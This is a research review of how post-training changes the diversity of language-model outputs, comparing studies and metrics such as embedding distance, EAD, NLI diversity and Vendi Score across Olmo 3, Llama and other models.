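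The two sides of this dispute are partly answering different questions. Shypula and colleagues ask how much usable variety a person gets from a model. Much of the earlier work is about whether tuning makes a model stop giving good answers that it used to give. After reinforcement learning, a model might produce more distinct working programs per batch but no longer produce some unusual ones that the SFT model occasionally wrote. For someone who wants a fair spread of opinions or a rare plot, losing unusual answers matters more than gaining variety per batch.

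### Other evidence on quality and variety

Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues had already tried to measure quality and diversity separately in *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs*. They adapted two measures from image generation and applied them to models such as Llama 2 and Mistral. Precision reflects how many of a model's texts resemble the reference texts, and recall is the coverage measure that Peeperkorn and colleagues also used. The study found a trade-off between the two. Reporting both numbers shows when quality rose while coverage fell, which a single score that multiplies them together can hide.

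*Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) partly supports Shypula and colleagues with a different kind of evidence. It examines how strongly uncertainty about the next token leads to answers with different meanings. In a regression that allows for differences between tasks, semantic diversity rises with uncertainty per token in both base and tuned models, but the slope on the log-odds of the diversity score is 0.688 for base models and 2.011 for tuned ones. If uncertainty per token rises by 0.5, the odds increase by a factor of 1.4 for a base model and 2.7 for a tuned one.

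Much of a base model's uncertainty therefore seems to produce differences that barely change the meaning, which fits the view that its raw variety overstates its useful variety. But a steeper slope doesn't make tuned models more diverse overall, because they usually have much less uncertainty per token, as Yang and colleagues found with the branching factor. The study also measures differences in meaning by cosine distance, which doesn't reflect the quality of an answer.

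*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) provides contrary evidence. It compares base models of several sizes with their official instruction-tuned versions. Each model wrote stories that began "Once upon a time". The base models were given those words to continue, which should have kept them on task more often than a bare request would. The measure is the entropy of story attributes such as location, so a higher score means more varied settings. The tuned models scored substantially lower, even when they brainstormed ideas first or wrote several stories at once with an instruction to vary them.

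Gibberish should inflate this measure less than it inflates embedding distance, because a string of random words has no setting. But a rambling base-model story could still name an unusual place, so the measure doesn't fully control for quality. The result makes it less likely that incoherence explains the whole loss of diversity in stories, the same kind of writing in which Shypula and colleagues found a gain.

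If a base model's extra variety were all noise, combining the model with its tuned version should only make the output worse. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) evaluates one such combination, BACo, on every pairing of 11 diversity measures with 2 quality measures. On average, BACo balanced quality and diversity better than the competing methods for all the semantic measures and most of the lexical ones, and most of the gain was semantic. This suggests that base models can produce some usable variety that their tuned versions rarely produce, but it doesn't show how much, since the comparison is between methods of generating text.

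*Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) merges the two models by taking the lower layers, up to a chosen point, from the tuned model and the rest from the base model. For Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5, nearly every merged model had higher semantic diversity than the tuned one, and diversity generally moved toward the tuned model's level as more layers came from it. In Qwen 2.5's stories, however, some intermediate merges were more diverse than even the base model. These merges may have produced new plots, or their mismatched layers may have garbled the text. A diversity score that ignores quality would rise in either case.

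## How much of the loss is removed errors, and how much is fewer good answers?

Shypula and colleagues' scores combine quality with variety, so they can rise even when a model's good answers become more alike. To find out whether good answers disappear, we have to measure them separately from the bad ones. Karouzos and colleagues did this for Olmo 3 on six tasks whose answers a program can check: three sets of maths problems, two sets of programming tasks (HumanEval and MBPP), and the instructions in IFEval.

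### Splitting the loss in two

Dₐ is the mean cosine distance between all sixteen answers to a prompt, and D꜀ covers only the correct ones, on prompts with at least two. The gap Dₐ − D꜀ is the variety that wrong answers add. Between a base model and its tuned version,

fall in Dₐ = fall in D꜀ + fall in (Dₐ − D꜀)

The fall in D꜀ is narrowing among correct answers, and the rest comes from having fewer or less varied errors.

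Suppose a base model answers a problem four times and gets it right twice. The two correct answers are 0.10 apart, and each of the other five pairs is 0.40 apart. The average distance across all pairs, Dₐ, is (0.10 + 5 × 0.40)/6 = 0.35, and the average across correct pairs, D꜀, is 0.10. After tuning, all four answers are correct and every pair is 0.05 apart, so both measures are 0.05. Dₐ has fallen by 0.30 and D꜀ by 0.05, so the loss among correct answers is about 17% of the loss among all answers.

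Good answers can lose much of their variety and still account for only a small share of the loss. In this example they are half as far apart as before, and their share is small only because the base model's errors were so varied.

Karouzos and colleagues report that 83.4% of the fall in diversity remains among correct answers on IFEval, 57–64% on maths, 38% on MBPP and under 10% on HumanEval. The next table compares these figures with shares recalculated from the scores in their appendix, for the final Instruct model.

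| Task | Dₐ, base to Instruct | D꜀, base to Instruct | Share persisting, recalculated | Share persisting, as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 91% | 83.4% |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.146 to 0.057 | 0.119 to 0.057 | 70% | 57–64% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 to 0.078 | 0.135 to 0.074 | 65% | 57–64% |
| MATH-Geometry | 0.198 to 0.101 | 0.145 to 0.087 | 60% | 57–64% |
| MBPP | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 62% | 38% |
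| HumanEval | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 10% | Under 10% |

For the final Think model, the recalculated shares are 95% on IFEval, 70–71% on maths and 65% on MBPP. Most differences from the published figures are modest, but the one on MBPP changes the conclusion. The published 38% equals 100% minus the recalculated 62%, so the paper may have reported the share due to removed errors by mistake. If so, HumanEval is the only one of the six tasks where removed errors explain most of the loss.

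The structure of the programs supports that reading. Karouzos and colleagues also compared the syntax trees of correct programs, which show how a program's parts fit together. On MBPP, the average structural distance fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.69 in Instruct and 0.59 in Think. On HumanEval, it was 0.59 in both the base model and Instruct, and 0.53 in Think.

### Are the correct answers comparable?

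Because D꜀ includes only problems that a model solves at least twice, the base and tuned models are scored on different problems. HumanEval is the extreme case, since the base model solved only 23 of its 164 problems (14%) within sixteen attempts. The appendix gives the base model's accuracy per attempt as 1.6% in one place and 18% in another. If 1.6% is right, the model wrote about 42 correct programs, and no more than about 20 problems could have had two or more. The figure of "under 10%" therefore depends on few problems.

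This mismatch could hide some narrowing. On MATH-Geometry, the base model is right about a fifth of the time and the Think model about half the time, so the base model's correct answers probably come mostly from easier problems. Those problems tend to have one obvious method, which would lower the base model's D꜀. But a base model can also reach the right number and then ramble, which would make its correct answers look more varied than they are.

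IFEval has a looser definition of "correct" than the other tasks. An answer passes if it meets constraints such as a word limit, even if it is badly written. The share of diversity loss that occurs among correct answers is largest on IFEval, but some of that loss could come from removing badly written answers that passed.

The Vendi Score, which measures the effective number of distinct answers, is also hard to compare between sets of different sizes because it tends to grow with the number of answers. On GSM8K, the base model scores 1.7 among its roughly 8.5 correct answers, while Think scores 1.3 among about 15. Equal-sized sets would probably show a larger gap.

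Embeddings may also miss differences in method. Two solutions to an equation share most of their numbers and vocabulary, even if one factorises and the other completes the square. Some newer work therefore compares methods directly. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) compares the sequences of reasoning steps in verified solutions, and *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) describes a measure in which a calibrated language-model judge assesses how much strategies vary among correct solutions.

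*RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (2025) grouped the solution paths of 7B models and counted the distinct ones. Reinforcement learning sharply reduced the number of incorrect paths, but it also reduced the number of correct ones. SFT on a base model increased the number of correct paths. In Olmo 3, by contrast, Think's SFT stage cut the distance between correct GSM8K answers from 0.135 to 0.060. Both results can hold, because a model that succeeds more often can produce more distinct correct paths even if its solutions become more alike on average. The Olmo 3 scores also exclude the Think models' reasoning, including any other paths a model explored before answering.

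### What repeated attempts gain

One practical test is majority voting, in which the model answers a problem sixteen times and the most frequent final answer becomes its response. On GSM8K, voting raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but Think's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that sixteen nearly identical answers provide no independent information.

However, voting could have added at most about four points to Think's score, because every model found the right answer at least once in sixteen attempts on 94–97% of the problems. The base model also ended up well below Think's single-answer score.

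Comparing models at equal accuracy is fairer. On MATH-Algebra, Think with its reasoning switched off and the RL-Zero maths model were both right about 49% of the time. Voting added 7 points for Think and 15 for RL-Zero. RL-Zero's correct answers were also about twice as far apart as Think's (0.119 compared with 0.055), and Karouzos and colleagues attribute its larger gain to this greater diversity.

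But the vote counts only final answers, and all correct solutions to these problems should end in the same one, so the vote depends directly on how the wrong answers are spread. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time. If all its wrong attempts give the same number, that number will usually win. If they are spread evenly over six numbers, each gets about 10% and the right answer usually wins. Varied methods might also help, but only by making the errors more varied. So errors that look like noise in the decomposition can be useful when voting.

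Voting lowers accuracy when wrong answers match. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, it made every model less accurate. The base model's accuracy fell from 10.0% to 8.6%.

Another test is whether any of the sixteen attempts is right. Here the tuned Olmo 3 models mostly match or beat the base model, despite their narrower answers:

| Task | Base | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
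| MATH-Algebra | 76% | 79% | 81% |
| MATH-Geometry | 50% | 60% | 63% |
| MBPP | 54% | 58% | 53% |
| HumanEval | 14% | 96% | 98% |
| TruthfulQA | 29% | 19% | 20% |

Someone who can check sixteen answers therefore loses little by using a tuned model on maths or code. But Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) note in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* that with hundreds of attempts, base models often solve more problems than models trained with reinforcement learning.

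They also found that losing wrong answers isn't always harmless. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B on maths problems, rewarding only correct final answers, and compared the answers each model gave during training with an equal number drawn from the same model before training. On problems the model still hadn't solved, training reduced the number of different final answers.

A model learns nothing from the reward on a problem when every attempt fails, so Song and colleagues infer that the narrowing on unsolved problems spread from the problems the model had solved. A model that gives fewer different wrong answers to an unsolved problem may miss a right answer it would otherwise have tried. The model trained with reinforcement learning did eventually solve fewer of the training problems than the untrained model did with the same number of attempts.

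### Several answers in one

Most open-ended questions have no answer key, so nobody can compute D꜀ for them. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) instead asked whether tuned answers leave out anything useful that base answers contain. They argue that much of the apparent loss of diversity comes from quality control, and that one long tuned answer often combines information spread over several base answers.

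The study compared the 7B versions of Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat on 434 controversial yes-or-no questions (ConflictingQA) and 50 open-ended questions, such as requests for advice (LIMA-OE). Each model gave five answers per question at temperature 0.5. The study also tested the base model with URIAL, a prompt containing instructions and three examples of good answers. Self-similarity is the share of distinct word stems that two answers have in common, averaged over all pairs. GPT-4 rated helpfulness from 1 to 5.

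| Questions | Model | Helpfulness | Length in words | Self-similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConflictingQA | Base | 2.21 | 37 | 0.17 |
| ConflictingQA | Base with URIAL | 4.00 | 203 | 0.23 |
| ConflictingQA | Chat | 4.78 | 412 | 0.36 |
| LIMA-OE | Base | 3.08 | 149 | 0.11 |
| LIMA-OE | Base with URIAL | 4.34 | 261 | 0.24 |
| LIMA-OE | Chat | 4.94 | 552 | 0.34 |

The URIAL rows support part of the argument. Prompting the base model to answer properly, without any tuning, produces about a third of the rise in self-similarity on ConflictingQA and more than half on LIMA-OE. The worked examples in the prompt may also narrow the answers, so the removal of bad text may not explain all of that rise.

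To test for lost information, Lake and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how fully a Chat answer covered a base answer to the same question, from 1 (the base answer was completely new) to 5 (it was redundant). On LIMA-OE, base answers with new content tended to be unhelpful, and helpful ones mostly repeated content from the Chat answer. This is the opposite of what we would expect if tuning suppressed useful content. Measuring the overlap in word stems gave the same result.

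This is good evidence that Chat seldom drops a whole helpful answer. It is weaker evidence about single ideas, because a rambling reply gets a low rating even if it contains an original suggestion. Five samples also rarely contain anything unusual. An idea that the base model offers 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of appearing in them, and the low temperature probably makes rare ideas even rarer.

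For ConflictingQA, GPT-4 also sorted the answers into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". The base model mostly answered yes or no, while Chat shifted strongly toward "both" and was more consistent across samples. Lake and colleagues describe this as a move from distributional pluralism, where different samples express different views, to Overton pluralism, where one answer presents a range of views. For example, a base model that answers "yes" three times and "no" twice has a stance entropy of 0.67, while a tuned model that answers "both" five times has an entropy of zero, even though each of its answers contains both views.

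Combining different views in long answers can't explain every case of similar answers. On ConflictingQA, GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers averaged only 98 words, a quarter the length of Chat's, but were even more alike (0.45).

Lake and colleagues also tried to make the base model imitate Chat by giving it examples of Chat's answers and a summary of the answer it should reproduce. On LIMA-OE, the closest of five attempts was about as similar to the Chat answer as two Chat answers are to each other (0.33 compared with 0.34). On ConflictingQA, it was somewhat less similar (0.31 compared with 0.36). So the base model can produce much of what Chat writes when given strong hints. The experiment didn't test whether Chat can still produce all the base model's good answers.

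### Does one broad answer replace several?

For a factual question, one good answer is often enough. Someone who asks whether fasting is healthy is better served by an answer that sets out the evidence on both sides than by a "yes" or "no" that depends on chance. On the contested topics in PRISM, the base model gave 4.6 effective answers, while both final Olmo 3 models gave 1.6. If the final models' answers are balanced overviews, a reader may have lost little.

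That depends on what the overview includes. If it always leaves out the same minority view, asking again won't reveal that view, but varied answers might. An overview also doesn't help a researcher who samples a model many times to estimate the distribution of opinions in a population. If 70% of people would say yes and 30% no, the researcher can't estimate that split from a model that always answers "both".

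A story has to commit to one plot, so it can't include five alternatives the way an answer can list five premises. Lake and colleagues studied only questions, so their findings don't show that stories from tuned models combine what several base-model stories offered.

Olmo 3's stories became much less varied after post-training. The base model's sixteen stories per prompt had a Vendi Score of 6.9, while both final models scored about 2.6. But GPT-4.1 mini, the judge model Karouzos and colleagues used, preferred each final model's stories to the base model's 97.3% of the time. By that judgment, a user who wants one story is clearly better off with a tuned model.

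The win rate doesn't show how much of the lost variety was worth keeping. A rough story with an unusual plot can lose to a polished conventional one and still be useful to a writer. But the base model's 6.9 surely includes some stories that nobody would want.

The later training stages give a partial answer, because they start from a model that already writes competently. After SFT, Instruct won 93.1% of comparisons with the base model, and its Vendi Score was 3.2. DPO and RLVR then lowered the score to 2.6. This last drop, about 14% of the total fall, is unlikely to come from removing incoherent text. The fall from 6.9 to 3.2 at SFT could include both lost nonsense and lost plots. To separate the two, readers would have to judge which of the base model's stories were worth having.

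## Why do measures of wording and measures of meaning disagree?

For stories written by Olmo 3's Think model, measures of meaning and wording move in opposite directions. Between the base model and the final assistant, the average embedding distance between sixteen stories for one prompt, the measure of meaning, falls from 0.54 to 0.20, while EAD, the measure of wording, rises from 0.23 to 0.80. EAD alone would suggest that post-training more than tripled the variety. Karouzos and colleagues computed both measures on 15 tasks. For both final models, Think and Instruct, embedding distance fell on all 15, but EAD rose on ten and fell on five.

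### Opposite results side by side

The next table compares this result with those of four other studies. The LLaMA rows come from Kirk and colleagues' summarisation experiment. The rows for OLMo and for six model families come from *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (Guo, Shang and Clavel, 2024). The Llama 2 and 3.1 rows come from *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, and the OLMo 2 row comes from Khoriaty and colleagues. Scores that take quality into account are left out.

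| Models and stages | Outputs | Diversity | Wording | Syntax | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, SFT to RLHF | Summaries | Per-input | Falls | – | Falls |
| LLaMA 7B, SFT to RLHF | Summaries | Across-input | Falls slightly | – | Falls slightly |
| OLMo 7B, SFT to DPO | Stories | Across-input | Rises | Falls | No marked change |
| Six families, base to assistant | Stories | Across-input | Rises | Falls | Falls less than syntax |
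| Llama 2 and 3.1, SFT to preference tuning | Programs | Per-input | d = −0.83 | d = −1.30 | d = −1.86 |
| Llama 2 and 3.1, SFT to preference tuning | Stories | Per-input | d = +1.48 | – | d = −2.39 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think, base to final | Stories | Per-input | 0.23 to 0.80 | – | 0.54 to 0.20 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think, SFT to final | Stories | Per-input | 0.73 to 0.80 | – | 0.24 to 0.20 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to RLVR | Instructions, equal lengths | Per-input | Falls | – | Falls |

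Variety of meaning doesn't rise in any row of the table, but wording becomes more varied in stories and less varied in summaries and programs. The type of text therefore seems to matter, which is how Guo and colleagues explain why their results differ from those of Kirk and colleagues.

But the task can't be the whole explanation. Olmo 3 summarised Reddit posts, as Kirk and colleagues' models did. When DPO followed SFT on the Instruct route, EAD on those summaries rose from 0.69 to 0.71 while embedding distance fell from 0.27 to 0.20. Kirk and colleagues saw both measures fall. Their models differed from Olmo 3 in age, training data and tuning method (PPO instead of DPO), and any of these could explain the different results.

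### Guo and colleagues' benchmark

Guo and colleagues tested models with 7 to 12 billion parameters from six families: Llama 3.1, Mistral NeMo, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2, Falcon and OLMo. Base models continued Wikipedia passages. Assistants translated French news into English, summarised BBC articles, wrote the next line of a dialogue, and continued a story from a Reddit prompt. Each model wrote one output for each of 10,000 inputs per task, at temperature 0.6, so all the scores measure across-input diversity.

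They measured three kinds of diversity:

- Lexical diversity is distinct-n, averaged over sequences of one, two and three words.
- Syntactic diversity is the average distance between sentence structures. A parser turns each sentence into a tree that links its words and labels them as nouns, verbs and so on. An algorithm then compares the trees without looking at the words themselves.
- Semantic diversity is the mean cosine distance between sentence embeddings, divided by two so that it runs from 0 to 1.

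Guo and colleagues studied the effect of tuning only on stories. In OLMo, SFT hardly changed lexical, syntactic or semantic diversity, while DPO raised lexical diversity and lowered syntactic diversity. Across all six families, the assistants used more varied words than their base models but less varied syntax, and their semantic diversity fell less than their syntactic diversity. Preference tuning can't explain all of this, because Guo and colleagues list the Mistral and Falcon assistants as trained with SFT alone.

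The semantic score had little room to fall. On a scale from 0 to 100, the six assistants' stories scored between 41.9 and 43.9, compared with 44.2 for the story prompts and 44.9 for the human stories. A score of 50 would mean an average cosine similarity of zero, so sentences from different stories were almost unrelated. The assistants' translations scored between 42.2 and 44.0, about the same as their stories, even though a translator can't choose the content. The score therefore seems to depend mostly on how varied the inputs are.

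Karouzos and colleagues found a large loss of diversity at SFT, which they present as a challenge to Guo and colleagues' finding that SFT has little effect. Both findings can be correct, because Karouzos and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt, while Guo and colleagues compared answers to different prompts.

The human stories were more diverse than every assistant's stories on all three measures, and the gap was widest in syntax (65.4 for humans and 52.6 to 58.1 for the assistants). But in dialogue, the assistants' word choice was more varied than that of the human reference lines, which came from scripts for English learners.

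Two measures computed from the same sentence trees can also disagree. Guo and colleagues measured syntactic diversity as the average distance between trees, and estimated recall as the share of sentence structures in human stories that a model's stories cover. Falcon has the lowest syntactic diversity of the six assistants (52.6) but covers 75% of the human structures. Gemma 2 has a higher diversity score (57.6) but covers only 38%. A model can have a high average distance by alternating between a few very different structures, but those few structures may cover little of what people write.

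### Three answers, two ways to vary them

Suppose someone asks a model three times for a way to reduce traffic in a town. It might give these answers:

- Charge drivers who enter the centre.
- Make motorists pay a downtown entry fee.
- Put tolls on every road into town.

Another model might give these:

- The town could charge steep road tolls.
- The town could run free night buses.
- The town could build new cycle lanes.

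| Set | Distinct words / all words | Sentence structures | Ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 20/20 = 1.00 | 3 | 1 |
| Template | 15/21 = 0.71 | 1 | 3 |

The paraphrases score higher on diversity of wording and syntax, although someone who wanted options would prefer the template set. An embedding measure would probably rank the template set higher, but all six sentences are about town traffic, which would bring the embeddings in each set closer together.

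The three kinds of diversity are only loosely related in real outputs too. In Guo and colleagues' benchmark, lexical diversity had a correlation of −0.14 with semantic diversity and 0.13 with syntactic diversity. Syntactic and semantic diversity were more closely related (0.55). They also found that lexical diversity rose steadily with size in Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, while semantic diversity stayed flat.

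### Longer answers and repeated passages

Longer answers reduce lexical diversity scores, and EAD only partly corrects for this. Guo and colleagues avoided the problem by randomly drawing 40,000 n-grams from each model's outputs, whatever their total length.

The test Karouzos and colleagues used can't support their conclusion that answer length does not explain their results. For each task, they averaged answer length and embedding distance over all 13 models, and they found that tasks with longer answers did not consistently have more diverse ones. Answers to GSM8K and TruthfulQA, for instance, both average about 140 words, but their mean distances are 0.13 and 0.26. Ruling out an effect of length on the loss of diversity would require comparing the lengths of base and tuned answers within each task.

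Base models also tend to get stuck repeating themselves, which lowers a lexical score even when the answers have nothing in common. Suppose a model writes sixteen stories of 800 tokens each and never repeats a three-token sequence. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, EAD for three-token sequences is 1, its maximum. Now suppose that, after the first 100 tokens, twelve of the stories each repeat a 20-token sentence until the end. Each of these contains only about 120 different sequences, and EAD falls to 0.39. Embedding distance could stay high, because the twelve stories may still be about different things.

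This probably explains much of the rise in Olmo 3's EAD. EAD averages over sequences of one to five tokens, and a score as low as 0.23 is hard to reach without a lot of verbatim repetition. If the base model had repeated the same passages in different stories, the stories' embeddings would have been close together, but their average distance was 0.54, the highest of any task. So most of the repetition was probably within single stories. Karouzos and colleagues instead interpret the pattern as tuned models expressing the same content in varied phrasing. Both explanations can be partly right.

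Sampling settings also strongly affected the base model's EAD. At the model's recommended settings (temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.7), EAD on stories was 0.36 instead of 0.23, while embedding distance rose only from 0.54 to 0.59. Low temperatures make repetitive loops more likely, which fits the explanation above. However, 0.36 is still less than half of Think's 0.80.

Comparing two tuned models largely avoids the problem of loops. From Think's SFT model to its final version, EAD on stories rises from 0.73 to 0.80 and embedding distance falls from 0.24 to 0.20. On the Instruct route, EAD rises from 0.72 to 0.79 and embedding distance falls from 0.28 to 0.20. Here the phrasing does seem to become more varied while the content becomes more alike, but the rise in EAD is about an eighth of the rise from the base model.

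EAD and embedding distance both fell in the OLMo 2 study. Its answers were short and of equal length, which left little room for loops. On similar instructions, Olmo 3's EAD did not fall, and was 0.51 for the base model, 0.52 for Instruct and 0.65 for Think. The studies also used different temperatures and generations of OLMo, so length may not be the only reason their results differ.

Loops are less likely to explain the rise in wording diversity that Guo and colleagues found. If stories averaged 300 words, a sample of 40,000 n-grams would contain only about four from each story, so it would rarely include a repeated passage more than once. This makes their result better evidence that tuned models use a wider vocabulary across stories.

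### Wording and syntax in programs

Preference tuning made the wording and syntax of programs more uniform. Shypula and colleagues measured lexical diversity with EAD on four-token sequences. To measure syntactic diversity, they replaced all variable names with standard ones, split each program's syntax tree into small pieces, and calculated the share of distinct pieces in each pair of programs. Compared with SFT, DPO lowered syntactic diversity (d = −0.90) and lexical diversity (d = −0.63), and reinforcement learning lowered them more (d = −2.43 and −1.20). In stories, both methods raised lexical diversity (d = +1.12 for DPO and +3.60 for reinforcement learning).

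However, the loss of variety in the form of programs nearly disappeared when Shypula and colleagues counted only programs that run. The difference between the SFT models and all the preference-tuned models was then −0.05 for wording and −0.32 for syntax, neither statistically significant. The differences in embedding distance (d = −1.39) and in what the programs compute (d = −1.31) remained large. Most of the SFT models' extra variety in form therefore seems to have come from programs that failed to run. Among programs that run, those from the preference-tuned models were about as varied in form as those from the SFT models, but more often did the same thing.

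The traffic paraphrases show the same pattern, but this comparison uses program outputs and involves no encoder or judge model.

### What embeddings measure besides ideas

Embeddings reflect topic, tone and format as well as ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues' test showed that a shared prompt makes answers look similar even when their ideas differ. If tuning gives every answer a friendly opening and a bulleted list, the embeddings may also move closer together, even if the ideas stay as varied as before.

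The choice of encoder also changes the measured loss of diversity. Karouzos and colleagues scored the diversity of correct programs with a general text encoder, with UniXcoder (an encoder trained on code), and by comparing syntax trees. The table shows the change from the base model to the final Instruct model, calculated from their scores.

| Measure on correct programs | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
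| Distance, general text encoder | −26% | −70% |
| Distance, code encoder | −15% | −62% |
| Distance between syntax trees | No change | −25% |

On MBPP, correct programs became more alike by all three measures, though the size of the change varied. On HumanEval, the loss of diversity was small or absent, depending on the measure, and the result is uncertain because the base model solved so few of the problems. Someone using only the general encoder would have reported a loss on both tasks and could not have known that the HumanEval result was weaker.

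Incoherent text also affects embedding distance unpredictably and does not always increase it. Guo and colleagues scored OLMo at several points in pretraining, starting with the untrained model, which produces random tokens. Lexical diversity was exceptionally high at first and dropped sharply by the first checkpoint, after two billion tokens of training, while semantic diversity started low and rose. The encoder apparently placed the random strings close together, perhaps because they were all equally unlike normal text. However, a base model's mistakes are much milder than random tokens, and an off-topic answer could still be far from the others.

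### When mistakes look like disagreement

NLI diversity is higher when answers contradict one another, whether they express different opinions or some of them are wrong. When Karouzos and colleagues switched off reasoning in Olmo 3 Think, its accuracy on GSM8K arithmetic problems fell from 93% to 75%. Embedding distance hardly changed (0.051 to 0.052), but NLI diversity rose from 0.70 to 0.87. On algebra problems, accuracy fell from 77% to 49% and NLI diversity rose from 0.73 to 0.91. The model's answers contradicted one another more often because more of them were wrong, as Karouzos and colleagues also conclude, and not because it had found new methods.

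NLI diversity is also less reliable for long answers. The classifier was trained on single sentences, so Karouzos and colleagues compared each pair of answers sentence by sentence, in order. If one story has an extra opening sentence, every later sentence is compared with the wrong one. Most mismatched sentences neither entail nor contradict each other, so these pairs score about 1. This may be why NLI diversity on stories barely changed from the base model to Think (1.16 to 1.12) while embedding distance fell by 63%. Kirk and colleagues' finding of no meaningful difference in NLI diversity is therefore weak evidence that RLHF preserved variety.

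### How well the measures match human judgement

In 2021 Tevet and Berant published a test of diversity measures, *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*. As Khoriaty and colleagues describe it, crowd workers wrote five different continuations of a text, then chose one and paraphrased it five times. A good measure should score the different continuations higher than the paraphrases. A measure's accuracy is the share of sets it sorts correctly with the best possible cut-off score, and guessing would give about 50%.

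The table shows the results that Khoriaty and colleagues list for distinct-n and for an embedding measure based on Sentence-BERT, a common encoder. The ranges cover continuations of a prompt, replies in a dialogue and story endings.

| Test | Distinct-n | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, full collection (McDiv) | 74–75% | 83–90% |
| Accuracy, subset (McDiv nuggets) | 51% | 76–85% |
| Accuracy, smaller collection (ConTest) | 68–77% | 79–90% |
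| Correlation with sampling temperature (DecTest) | 0.76–0.92 | 0.65–0.80 |

On the McDiv nuggets subset, varied and paraphrased sets had almost the same distinct-n scores, so distinct-n was no better than guessing at telling them apart. The embedding measure still sorted most sets correctly. Distinct-n was better at detecting changes in temperature, which affects how a model words its answers but not necessarily what they are about. If an experiment measures only wording, raising the temperature can therefore appear to restore diversity even when the ideas are no more varied than before.

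This is limited support for using embeddings to detect a loss of ideas. The test used short texts written by people, and compared sets of five separate ideas with sets of five versions of one idea. It doesn't show that a fall in distance from 0.54 to 0.20 corresponds to any particular loss of ideas, or that the measure works when half the answers are incoherent. According to Guo and colleagues, Tevet and Berant found a notable gap between automatic measures and human judgement. They also found that people struggle to rate the diversity of more than ten sentences at once, so it would be hard to check a score for sixteen stories by asking readers to rate the whole set.

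Zhang and colleagues' NoveltyBench (2025) avoids that difficulty by asking people about two answers at a time. But its classifier's 79% agreement with human labels was measured on only 100 pairs, so the true rate could be from about 70% to 86%. Khoriaty and colleagues point out that another measure's agreement with this classifier may show only that two models agree with each other. The same objection applies to a validation they cite as Zhang and colleagues (2025b), which used GPT-4o instead of crowd workers.

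Khoriaty and colleagues' (2026) surprise-based score was less accurate than the embedding measure in every part of the McDiv and ConTest collections, even when they computed it with a much larger model, Qwen3-30B. They chose the formula after seeing results on the whole benchmark, so its accuracy on new data may be lower.

They also found a flaw in the benchmark. Workers tended to pick dramatic endings to paraphrase, and a language model assigns these lower probability than ordinary endings. This can raise the scores of repetitive sets on any measure based on how improbable the text is, though it should matter less for measures based on embeddings.

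### What would show a loss of ideas

To show that a model has fewer ideas after tuning, a study needs to compare equal numbers of answers cut to equal lengths, as Khoriaty and colleagues did. It also needs to score the full answers, because the plots of different stories may diverge only after the first hundred tokens. It should report repetition within each answer separately from overlap between answers. Otherwise, a tuned model can appear to have a richer vocabulary just because it no longer gets stuck in loops like the base model.

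The loss of diversity should also appear with several encoders, preferably trained on different data, and with at least one measure that doesn't use embeddings. For programs, that measure can compare what they output when run. For stories, readers or a judge model could summarize each premise in one sentence, and researchers could count the different premises. This would remove most of the effect of style, although a judge model might describe different plots in the same stock phrases.

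Finally, people need to label some of the answers from both the base and the tuned model. None of the comparisons in the table at the start of this section includes such labels. The existing validations tested the measures on other texts, and a measure's errors may be different for a base model's rambling than for an assistant's polished prose. With 50 prompts and 20 pairs of answers per prompt from each model, people would have to judge 2,000 pairs, less than twice as many as Zhang and colleagues labelled for NoveltyBench.

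## What should a tuned model be compared with?

Sixteen stories from a final Olmo 3 model have a Vendi Score of about 2.6. That is 62% below the base model's 6.9 and 19% below the 3.2 that Instruct scored after SFT. Both percentages are correct, but the first measures the loss over all of post-training and the second only the loss after SFT. Researchers also use a known ideal, groups of people and web pages as reference distributions. A tuned model can be less diverse than any of these without tuning being the cause.

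### Earlier versions of the same model

The base model is the obvious reference for measuring the effect of tuning because it shares the tuned model's architecture and pretraining. Karouzos and colleagues used it for all their Olmo 3 models. But base models often produce rambling text or fail to follow a bare request, so researchers usually have to prompt them differently. For this reason, *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) left base models out of its stage-by-stage comparison and tested them separately, with prompts that make them act like assistants.

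The form of the prompt can decide which model looks more diverse. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* gives raw scores for Llama 3.1 70B and for the Tulu 3 model that developers built on it with SFT, DPO and PPO. These are the natural-language scores for three forms of prompt:

| Form of prompt | Effective semantic diversity, base | Effective semantic diversity, PPO | Dissimilarity alone, base | Dissimilarity alone, PPO |
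|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare request | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Two examples | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| Two examples with reasoning | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.31 |

The base model has slightly more effective semantic diversity than the PPO model when the prompt contains only the request. When the prompt also includes two examples, the PPO model has nearly twice as much as the base model, mainly because the base model's quality rating drops from 0.56 to 0.41. The base model scores far higher on dissimilarity alone with either prompt. The choice of prompt matters most in studies that take quality into account.

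Using the SFT model as the reference avoids much of this problem, because it follows instructions and accepts the same chat template as the final assistant. Kirk and colleagues chose it to isolate the effect of RLHF. But this comparison misses any diversity lost during SFT. Olmo 3's Think model was about as diverse at the end of training as it was after SFT, so comparing only those two checkpoints would show no loss.

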